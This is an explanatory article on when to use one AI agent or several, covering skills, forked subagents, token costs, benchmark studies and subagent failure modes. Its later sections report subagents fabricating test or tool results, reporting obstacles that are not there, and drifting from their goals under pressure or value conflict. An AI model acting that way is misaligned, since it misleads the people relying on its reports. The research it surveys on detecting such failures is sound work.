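Anthropic, which has built some of the largest teams of agents, began advising some of its customers to use fewer subagents. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis describes companies that got better results after moving the work of routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main loop. At one company, having many specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing agent made it difficult to keep a consistent tone, and the added delay made the service worse for users.

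Multi-agent systems often grow because each team in a company builds an agent for its own product, and a central team then adds an orchestrator on top. This is an example of Conway's law, that organisations design systems that mirror their own structure. Anthropic says that such companies can end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents with no clear owner. Each team also adds sentences to the shared system prompt until the prompt's rules conflict, and tests only its own part, so nobody maintains a test of the whole system.

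The recommended replacement is a single agent with skills, the guidance files that Garg's subagents did not inherit. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when it needs it. It can load tools the same way. In the invoice job, one agent could load guidance on PDF fonts while writing the PDF code, and guidance on writing for bookkeepers when it reached the documentation. Its context would still include how it had rounded the totals. Anthropic says it cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, partly by loading skills and tools this way.

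*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) explains why a single agent suits online shopping. A customer who wants to return something may need an agent that knows the order history, the current cart and the product catalogue. With one subagent for each area, either every subagent needs access to everything or the orchestrator has to hand the task over partway through. Each handover can lose information, use several times as many tokens and add seconds of delay.

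Skills have a drawback too, because loading one takes an extra model turn. Shazal and Koen suggest putting instructions in the system prompt if at least a third of conversations need them, and the rest in skills. Safety rules and facts such as a customer's allergies always go in the system prompt.

The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic says that in comparisons across "several enterprise deployments", a single agent with skills "frequently" produced better results than either subagents or one large prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. The October article links to Shazal and Koen for this comparison, but they wrote "consistently". Neither article gives quality scores. One unnamed customer found that a single loop ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. The advice does run against Anthropic's immediate financial interest, since subagents use more tokens and Anthropic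 charges by the token. But it is based mostly on customer-facing agents, whose work is one continuous conversation, so it is a weaker guide to a coding job with separate parts.

Anthropic still recommends subagents under any of three conditions:

1. The single agent's performance measurably declines because its context has grown too large.
2. Several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the harness can discard afterwards.
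3. The single agent struggles to choose the right tool, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Checking the first condition requires a measurement, so a developer should try the single agent before adding subagents. The invoice job might meet the second condition if speed mattered enough, but it doesn't obviously meet either of the others.

Shazal and Koen add a case in which another agent should take over the conversation. A shop's pharmacy, for example, may already have an agent that follows separate legal rules. That agent should deal with the customer directly until the task is done. If the orchestrator passes messages back and forth instead, the answers get worse with every exchange.

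Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* makes the opposite case with an example from the same kind of business, in which a subagent reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. Anthropic says this works best when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear what information to extract. But ordinary software can sometimes do the same filtering. Shazal and Koen advise developers to build tools that return only the fields the model needs, which would make a subagent unnecessary for a simple order lookup. A subagent is more useful when deciding what is relevant takes judgement.

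Cost is another argument for one agent. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, because they had to copy context, coordinate the agents and summarise results. But a subagent can run on a cheaper model. Willison (2026) told a coding agent to choose a suitable less powerful model for each coding task and run it in a subagent. The agent saved this as a standing instruction and added that judgement and review should stay in the main loop. A subagent on a cheaper model can use several times as many tokens and still cost less, provided its mistakes don't create too much work for the expensive model.

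### Rigid roles and lost context

An older argument for single agents concerns systems in which every agent has a fixed role. Graham Neubig, who helped build OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, makes it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, a post from the period of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. He discusses CodeR, a system with a manager that plans and separate agents that reproduce the bug, find the faulty files, edit them and verify the result.

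Giving each step of a bug fix to a separate agent works if every bug fits the same sequence of steps. But the verifier may need to search for other files that could be affected, and only the agent that finds faulty files has the tools for that. That agent may also pass on only a summary, leaving out details the editor needs. Developers also have to maintain a separate prompt, and often separate code, for every role.

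Neubig proposed using one capable model with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. The hard part was giving that agent the right instructions for each task. OpenHands combined all the prompts into one, which cost more and could distract the model. Neubig also suggested retrieving only the relevant instructions, but knew of little research on doing this for agents. Skills put that idea into practice.

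The objection to rigid roles applies less to newer orchestrators. AOrchestra, for example, gives each subagent the tools its subtask needs, though the orchestrator must still decide what context to pass on. Neubig also accepts that separate agents make sense when one has access to privileged information or they act for different people.

Willison uses subagents regularly but likewise warns against dividing work among dozens of specialists. A main agent can debug its own code if it has enough tokens left. Willison thinks subagents are mainly useful for keeping token-heavy work out of the main context, which doesn't require a separate specialist for each role.

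Will Larson's experience suggests that some teams rarely need subagents. In *Building an internal agent*, Larson describes often thinking that a company's internal agent needed them, then finding a more natural solution each time. Larson eventually built them anyway, partly because it was an interesting problem. They worked fairly well, but Larson didn't find them "particularly important" to the company's existing workflows. Larson expected shorter waiting times to become their main benefit, and doubted that giving them less access would make the system meaningfully safer.

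Larson later added that subagents had become extremely useful in workflows run by ordinary code, where a program uses a model for one specific decision and then resumes control. For instance, a program could ask a subagent whether an email is a complaint and then follow its own rules for handling complaints. This doesn't contradict Larson's first impression, because no agent has to plan or divide the work. The evidence is one person's account of one company's workflows, without measurements.

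### When the model starts too many subagents

Even people who favour delegation don't want an agent to delegate everything. In its June 2026 guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that the model started parallel subagents more readily than earlier ones. It told developers to "use subagents frequently", but also to explain when delegation was appropriate.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns about orchestrators sitting idle while subagents run, but not about using too many subagents. It advises developers to make the tool that starts a subagent return immediately, and to give the orchestrator a separate tool for waiting when it needs a result. On coding tasks, this reduced average completion time by an amount Anthropic doesn't specify, with similar quality, token use and cost. The model still often waited for subagents to finish.

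By November, developers had the opposite problem as well. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Set expectations for subagents" for cases where "agent sessions start more subagents than the task needs". The two guides concern different models, and the newer section is for developers who see this particular problem, so Anthropic hasn't necessarily reversed its advice. Still, a general instruction to delegate frequently could make the problem worse with Fable 5.2. For the invoice job, a developer could be more specific and tell the orchestrator to build the interface itself, delegate the two writers, and not start a subagent for a question it can answer by reading one file.

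### Forked subagents as a compromise

Forked subagents inherit the orchestrator's whole conversation, so they meet Yan's first principle while still keeping their own work out of its context.

Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, recommend forks for continuing work the orchestrator has already begun. In their example, the orchestrator has traced a bug to a function and needs a subagent to fix it. A fresh subagent might have to reread the same files to recover the evidence. They also suggest a fork for an agent that saves lasting decisions from a conversation, since that agent needs the conversation itself. The article, which LangChain published, gives no measurements of the time or money saved.

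Prompt caching makes a fork cheaper than its long context suggests, but the saving depends on how long the fork runs. On Claude Fable 5.1, cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens, or 2.5% of the normal input price of $10. If the orchestrator's conversation contains 200,000 tokens, a fork processes all of it again with every request, which costs $0.05 each time. If a fresh subagent needs only 30,000 tokens of files, reading and caching them costs about $0.38, including Anthropic's surcharge of about 25% for caching new text. Processing them again costs less than a cent per request.

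On these assumptions, the fork is cheaper for up to eight requests and more expensive after that. Over 40 requests, the fork costs $2.00 and the fresh subagent about $0.67. Both figures leave out the new text that each subagent adds as it works, which should cost about the same either way. Shazal and Koen give a higher price for cached text, a tenth of the normal input price, which would make the fork more expensive from the third request. But if the subagent needed all 200,000 tokens, the fork would be cheaper no matter how long it ran.

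The cache also limits what a developer can change in a fork. It works only up to the first difference between two requests, so a fork with a different system prompt or set of tools loses most of the saving. Moving the fork to a cheaper model, as Willison does with coding subagents, also loses the orchestrator's cache.

For some tasks, the inherited history would be a disadvantage even if it were free. Bengre and Curme recommend fresh contexts for verifiers, because the orchestrator's diagnosis could influence the verifiers' judgement. They also prefer fresh contexts for researchers working in parallel on separate questions, since forking would give each researcher a copy of a history it doesn't need.

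Forks don't satisfy Yan's second principle either. If the orchestrator forks itself into a PDF writer and a CSV writer that run in parallel, each has the full conversation from before the split but no record of what the other does afterwards. If that conversation didn't specify how to round, the two forks can still produce €27.42 and €27.41. The orchestrator can avoid this by deciding on the rounding before it forks, or by waiting for the PDF writer to report its choice before starting the CSV writer, which loses the time that parallel work would have saved.

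## Measured comparisons of one agent and several

Several research groups and companies have compared teams of agents with single agents, and the results vary widely. In one study, a team did 81% better than a single agent on financial research, while another kind of team did 70% worse on planning. An average of such different results is not very informative, so the studies are most useful for learning which jobs gain from being split.

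### Token use as a confound

Suppose three agents produce a better invoice export than one agent, but use three million tokens instead of one million. The improvement might come from splitting the work or from the extra tokens. With two million more tokens, the single agent could have reread the specification, tested more cases or started again after a poor first attempt. The extra tokens are a confound, a second difference that could explain the result by itself.

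Anthropic's Research system and Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator produced some of the most impressive results for teams of agents. Both beat single agents by wide margins, but they also cost far more to run.

Giving both sides the same number of tokens removes the confound, but can bias the comparison against the team, which has to divide its budget among several agents and spend part of it on messages. If the budget is small, this leaves each agent little for the work. A very large budget can instead disadvantage the single agent, which may fill its context window before using all its tokens. A matched comparison shows which arrangement does better on the same token budget, while an unmatched one shows what each can achieve with the tokens it uses, which is helpful only if the study reports how many that was.

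### One agent and four kinds of team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold everything constant except how the agents were organised. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and the single agent got more rounds of work to make up for working alone. It competed against four kinds of team:

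- an orchestrator with subagents
- agents that debate with one another until they agree
- an orchestrator whose subagents can also talk to one another
- independent agents, whose outputs are simply joined together at the end

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes the study reports.

| Test | Type of work | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Independent agents |
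|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

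The 81% gain in finance is relative and amounts to 28 percentage points. Debating agents did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), though by small margins. Across all six tests and all four kinds of team, the average change was a 0.3% loss.

The agents' records suggest why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. A question about a merger divides naturally into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, and three subagents can research these at the same time. A single agent makes a diorite wall in PlanCraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. In the multi-agent version, the orchestrator had one subagent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Only the third did anything necessary, and the messages among the agents left it fewer tokens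 for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when more agents help. They fitted a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does by itself:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × p

Here p is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect falls to zero when p = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the model predicts that extra agents lower performance, because there is less left to improve and coordination still adds overhead.

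The 45% figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the 0.236 is exactly right. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for the fact that all the data come from only six tests. The rule did correctly predict the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The journal version, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". A low score for a single agent doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. One agent scored only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, and adding an orchestrator still lowered the average.

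Kim and colleagues' second claim, that teams are at the greatest disadvantage on tasks with many tools, has weaker support. It rests on a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. Because single agents are the most efficient arrangement, a negative coefficient means that they do worse relative to teams as tools are added, but Kim and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. On Workbench, the test with the most tools, the debating agents beat the single agent.

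The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for orchestrated ones, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than how much more often teams fail. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

The token budgets may not have matched. Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the orchestrator, with average success rates of 46.6% and 46.3%. Those figures are consistent only if the orchestrator's teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, the losses on planning are stronger evidence against teams, and the extra tokens may explain part of the gain in finance.

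The tasks were also short. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, so it was unlikely to fill its context window. The study therefore provides little evidence about jobs like the formalisation of tensor networks, where the material could not fit in a single window. The two coding tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That is too wide to tell whether an orchestrator made bug fixing slightly worse or slightly better.

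### How well current models delegate

A team may also do badly because its orchestrator delegates the wrong things. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MS-Eval* with eight newer models on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and turning the survey into a presentation. They judged that 89 of the tasks called for subagents and that one agent could do the other 77 efficiently alone. They then ran every task twice with each model, once with subagents available and once without.

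The first two columns of figures below show how often each model failed to delegate when it should have, and how often it delegated when it didn't need to. The last two compare runs with subagents to single-agent runs on the tasks the model chose to delegate. These are ratios converted from the study's indices, so 1.00 means no difference. The cost ratio covers only tasks the agents completed successfully.

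| Model | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Success ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.60 |
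| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents for almost everything and did worse at more than twice the cost. Kimi K3 delegated much less often and was the only model that improved in success rate, speed and cost. Over all 166 tasks, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. Qwen3.8-Max's success rate rose by the same 10.2 points, but it cost about $1 more per task.

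Token budgets were not matched. Each agent could take up to 100 steps and two hours, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, and in a team these limits applied separately to the orchestrator and each subagent. Extra spending might therefore explain Qwen's gain, but not Kimi's, since Kimi's cost fell. The losses of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 came despite the teams' higher combined limits. Kimi may have had a different advantage, because Ding and colleagues built their harness on Kimi-Code, which comes from the same company as the model.

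Ding and colleagues class 625 of the 1,328 pairs of runs as better with subagents available and 703 as worse. In 305 of the better cases and 254 of the worse ones, the main agent did all the work itself, so those differences must come from the changed instructions or from chance. Excluding those cases leaves 320 in which the result was better with delegation and 449 in which it was worse. Delegation most often helped by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context. In over half the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was a subagent's mistake that carried through to the result.

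Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own plan for each task, which told it exactly when to delegate. The model followed the plans almost perfectly, but its success rate stayed level with the single agent's. It took about 13% fewer steps and cost more than three times as much. This casts some doubt on their labels. They marked a task as needing subagents because it offered chances to work in parallel or keep material out of the main context, but those chances evidently don't guarantee a better answer.

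The descriptions of the available subagents strongly affected how the same model delegated. With general roles such as explorer and coder, it missed 52.8% of the tasks that called for delegation and delegated 9.0% of the others. When Ding and colleagues offered specialists instead, such as a financial market analyst, it missed 16.8% of the tasks that called for delegation and delegated 57.1% of the others. A developer who wants less delegation might start by shortening the list of specialists.

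Another approach is to train the orchestrator. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, taught a model to write a plan that sets out each agent's duty, the size of model it runs on and which other agents' outputs it receives. Software then carries out the plan and scores it:

reward = task success + bonus for using few tokens − penalty for a complicated structure

The penalty grows with the number of agents, the number of connections between them and the length of the longest chain. One score for a whole plan doesn't show which parts were good or bad, so Chen and colleagues also change one item at a time, for example by removing a connection or swapping in a smaller model. They run the altered plan and compare the two rewards. The training then adjusts only the part of the plan that differed. If a reviewer adds to the penalty without making answers more accurate, for example, the orchestrator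 should learn to leave it out.

COLLATOR had the best average score among the multi-agent methods tested on six sets of questions in reasoning, mathematics and programming, and a better balance between accuracy and token use. Chen and colleagues did not fix a token budget, and they counted the workers' tokens but not those the orchestrator used to write the plan. The questions are short and need no tools, such as school mathematics problems and single programming functions. Kim and colleagues warn that teams look much better on questions like these than on work that requires many steps in a changing environment. COLLATOR shows that a model can learn to build teams that use few tokens, but not whether that skill would carry over to a job like the invoice export.

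### A strong orchestrator with cheaper workers

Companies often split work among agents to save money rather than to improve results. In an Anthropic test reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Claude Fable 5 planned the work and cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 workers carried it out. On BrowseComp, this team reached 96% of Fable 5's own score at 46% of the cost. According to figures that *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* attributes to Anthropic, the team answered 86.8% of questions correctly at $18.53 per question, while Fable 5 alone answered 90.8% correctly at $40.56. That article is by Claude Fast, a company that sells an add-on for Claude Code.

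The price of tokens, as well as their number, confounds this comparison. Sonnet 5 cost a fifth as much per token as Fable 5 at the time, so moving the reading to Sonnet would save money even if the team read somewhat more. A third run with Sonnet 5 alone would show how much of the 86.8% depended on Fable's planning, but neither source includes one.

The same arrangement cost more without improving results on smaller problems. Claude Fast reports experiments from July 2026 by Lance Martin, the Anthropic engineer who later described the thousand-agent Fermat run. Martin used an easier subset of BrowseComp, on which each problem required reading about 370,000 tokens instead of 31 million. Combining Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 cost 60% more than using Fable 5 alone. These were one engineer's experiments, not an official Anthropic benchmark.

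Claude Fast explains the reversal by the cost of each handover. Suppose the orchestrator writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and gets back a report of the same length. Each text costs money twice, once when one model writes it and again when the other reads it. At the prices of July 2026 this comes to $0.144. Every million tokens that Sonnet reads instead of Fable saves $8, so delegation pays off when

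tokens read × $8 per million > $0.144

which means more than 18,000 tokens. At Sonnet's standard price, which applied from September, the threshold is about 22,000.

But this calculation predicts a saving of nearly $3 on each of Martin's smaller problems, where Martin found a loss. It leaves out the cost of several workers reading the same pages separately, and of starting each worker with an empty cache. For BrowseComp-style questions, the real threshold is probably well above 22,000 tokens, somewhere between the sizes of Martin's two kinds of problem.

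Abrams's *Coordinator pattern* (2026), a tutorial published by Anthropic, comes closer to a matched comparison. The task was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States and check all twenty facts on official pages. A Fable 5 orchestrator with Sonnet 5 workers did the task, as did a single Fable 5 agent with a strict rule to confirm each fact twice. The team and the single agent read about the same amount, but the single agent cost 2.5 times as much and took three times as long. Abrams describes the ratio as one sample that will vary from run to run.

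Without the strict rule, the single agent checked one source per fact and cost less than the team. Splitting the work into narrower briefs also raised the team's cost, because each worker has a fixed starting cost. The single agent and the team both wrote the list of parks from memory and listed Kings Canyon where Great Smoky Mountains belonged. The workers checked the facts they were given, but nobody had asked them to check the list.

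Whether the expensive model should be the orchestrator is less clear. Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better on BrowseComp-Plus than weak subagents under a strong one, in all three model families. Ruan and colleagues, however, saw a large drop in performance when they used a much smaller model as the orchestrator. A cheap subagent is a risk when the reading needs good judgement because, as Abrams notes, it may leave the detail that mattered out of its summary.

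For coding, Anthropic tested an arrangement in which Sonnet 5 did all the work itself and consulted Fable 5 about once per task, much like Yan's "smart friend". According to The Decoder, this reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, at 63% of the cost.

### Tasks whose parts depend on one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment in which agents could work independently and another in which they could not. In the first, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked separately, each on an assigned section of the code.

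The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories, and the separate agents had been told to stay inside them. Within those directories, the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token, so most of the coordinated agents' apparent advantage came from having more tokens and more places to search. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which suggests that running both would be worthwhile. Neither method used a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent with 27 million tokens could have found as many flaws.

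In the second experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy browser game. Here each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. The 80-agent teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, but merged few of them into the shared program. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share merged fell steeply as teams grew.

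Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding joint work. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in both versions.

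The games did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction, so the quality of the games is a poor measure of how well the agents coordinated. There was again no single agent to compare with. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which two coding models working together did worse than one alone, as one would expect from Yan's argument about unstated decisions.

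### Features that predict a gain or a loss

The amount of reading a task requires is the best guide to whether cheaper workers will save money. The two BrowseComp results used the same models and the same arrangement, but only the one with about 85 times more reading per problem saved money. Before delegating, a developer can estimate how many tokens each worker will read that the orchestrator would otherwise have to.

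Dependence between a task's parts matters more than the task's difficulty. Kim and colleagues scored each test's complexity from 0 to 1. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42, but using several agents produced the study's largest gain on Finance-Agent and its largest loss on PlanCraft. Agents could research parts of the financial questions separately, whereas each step in PlanCraft's Minecraft tasks depended on the one before.

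Reading also tends to be easier to divide among agents than writing. The clearest gains came from financial research and the national parks task, where subagents gathered information and the orchestrator combined it. When teams wrote a game together, the older models' changes often conflicted. Teams also showed no clear gain on SWE-bench Verified. However, none of these studies compared reading with writing under otherwise equal conditions, and divided writing often fails because the pieces depend on one another. The agents in the Fermat run wrote an enormous amount in parallel, but each piece had an exact statement that the others could rely on.

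The invoice job is mostly writing, with a moderate amount of reading. Its PDF and CSV writers can work separately only once the interface and the rounding rule are settled. On this evidence, splitting the job is unlikely to make the export more correct and would probably use more tokens. The likely benefit is the 35 minutes saved by running the subtasks in parallel.

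## Subagents that drift from the task or lack context

Splitting the invoice job saves 35 minutes only if no subagent has to do its part twice. The PDF subagent might lack a fact, misread its brief, drift from its task, get stuck, or report tests it never ran. These problems can look the same to the orchestrator, since the work arrives late or wrong each time, but they need different responses. For example, a subagent that can't open a file will still be stuck if the orchestrator repeats the brief, and giving it more background won't fix made-up test results.

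### Signs and responses

| Problem | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| It never received a fact | It asks, guesses, or reports that something is missing | Send the fact |
| It misread the brief | Its work is wrong from the first steps | Correct it, or restart with a better brief |
| It drifted | It starts well, then makes changes that no requirement explains | Correct it and restate the limits |
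| It is stuck | It repeats the same steps or errors | Remove the obstacle or reassign the work |
| It reports work it didn't do | No tool result supports the claim | Demand evidence |

A missing fact is easy to supply once the orchestrator knows about it, but agents often don't ask. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, needed information that other agents held. Whether an agent contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task named the agent with the missing document. One legal agent listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not provided" although agents it had never contacted held both. The agents worked for different people or organisations, so the results apply only partly to subagents under one orchestrator. Still, an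 orchestrator that reads "not provided" in a report should look for the item before concluding that it is unavailable.

The same goes for a report that something is impossible. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent whose browser tool was switched off reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched the pages from the command line. Other agents tend to accept such mistaken reports and stop trying.

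Timing helps to tell a misreading from drift, because a misreading affects the work from the start. Suppose the orchestrator writes "total" to mean the amount after tax, but the PDF subagent reads it as the amount before tax. The subagent's first version of the code will already be wrong. If the orchestrator catches this early, a one-line correction is enough. If it has to restart the subagent, it should rewrite the ambiguous sentence first, or the next subagent may misread it too. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites a classification of handover failures that includes this kind of shifting reference, along with missing data, corrupted messages and missing capabilities. A missing capability is a reason to reassign the work, since rewording the brief won't supply it.

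A stuck subagent may be following its brief. *AgentRx* (2026), a classification of agent failures, separates failures to follow the plan from cases where a safety or access rule blocks the agent or it can't reach a tool. The orchestrator can deal with these obstacles by granting access, repairing the tool or doing the step itself. If there is no obstacle and the subagent keeps failing, a stronger model may be worth its price.

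A subagent can be slow without being stuck. Adron Hall, a software developer, gives two examples in *Long-running coding agents* (Hall, 2026). An agent that spends twenty minutes on a slow integration test may be doing the right thing, but one that spends twenty minutes switching between two incompatible designs is not. To help tell them apart, the orchestrator can check whether anything has changed since it last looked.

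A false report is the hardest problem to see because it looks like success. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the distance between two places. The team gave an answer that supposedly came from a route-planning service. Only the record of tool results showed that the service had returned no route.

### How often these problems occur

Published counts of agent failures don't use these five categories, so they give only a rough idea of how common each problem is. In the best-known early count, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems, mostly running models from the GPT-4o period. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. The published version comes with more than 1,600 labelled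 records of runs. Repeated steps were the most common failure. Task derailment, the category closest to drift, accounted for about 7%.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it examined from developers' GitHub reports belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14 in the 2025 list. The 2025 list does make finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which is the part an orchestrator needs most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the percentages in any such study describe its own tasks and systems, and are not base rates for frontier coding agents. The book advises teams to read records of their own agents' work before choosing failure categories.

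Luan and colleagues provide a more recent count. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and people labelled the 536 failures by their main cause:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agents left an error or other obstacle unresolved | 203 | 38% |
| The plan, the actions and the outcome didn't agree | 139 | 26% |
| The agents broke a constraint | 125 | 23% |
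| The agents repeated themselves without progress | 69 | 13% |

The first and last rows roughly correspond to being stuck, and together they cover half the failures. Broken constraints could come from a misread brief or from drift. No row covers missing facts, so failures they caused may be counted in any of the four rows.

The labels also show that this kind of diagnosis is hard. Three trained people labelled each failure, and a fourth then reviewed the full record and their labels. The fourth person's final set of causes differed from the first three's combined set in 21% of cases. An orchestrator that sees only a short report has much less evidence, so it should treat its first diagnosis as a guess and test it by asking a question or looking at the files.

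### Goal drift in older and newer models

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its portfolio low. As it traded, it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as profit, but never told it directly to change. They compared the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure:

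drift = aligned share without pressure − aligned share with pressure

An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. Negative scores counted as zero. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful statement, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal, greatly reduced drift. With this version, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost perfectly on task for more than 100,000 tokens.

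Newer models do much better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Some models named the right goal but still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments.

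They also changed the goal in an agent's standing instructions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The agents got no message about the change, so this doesn't show that the models would ignore a direct correction. It does suggest that an orchestrator should tell a subagent plainly what has changed, instead of editing a shared instruction file and assuming the subagent will notice.

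*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in ordinary work, where nothing pushes the agent towards another goal. Agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and the harness compacted their context several times. A language model reviewed samples of their actions and judged that between 96% and 100% served the task, depending on the system. On the largest games, Kimi K3's share of on-task actions was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, and then rose, whereas gradual drift would have made it fall. In many of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke instructions about how to work, such as by starting to code when it was told only to plan.

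Agents followed their original plans less closely towards the end of their work. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that fitted its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, though nearly all the departures still served the goal. Many were additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. So drift from the overall goal seems uncommon in current models during normal coding. But checking whether actions serve that goal would miss a subagent that strays into someone else's part of the job. For example, a PDF subagent that rewrites the shared interface to produce better PDFs would still count as working towards the export.

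*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than one that agreed with them. The study linked drift to a long accumulated context, pressure from the surroundings, and the model's own values. An orchestrator could therefore expect a subagent to break an instruction to log full customer records more often than an instruction to keep them out of the logs.

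### Keeping track of a subagent's progress

An orchestrator needs a record of its subagents' work that is shorter than their transcripts. Hall suggests that each checkpoint state what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocked. He also keeps a table of active work that lists each task, its owner, the files and interfaces the owner may change, and the next decision. An orchestrator could keep such a table in a file so that it survives compaction.

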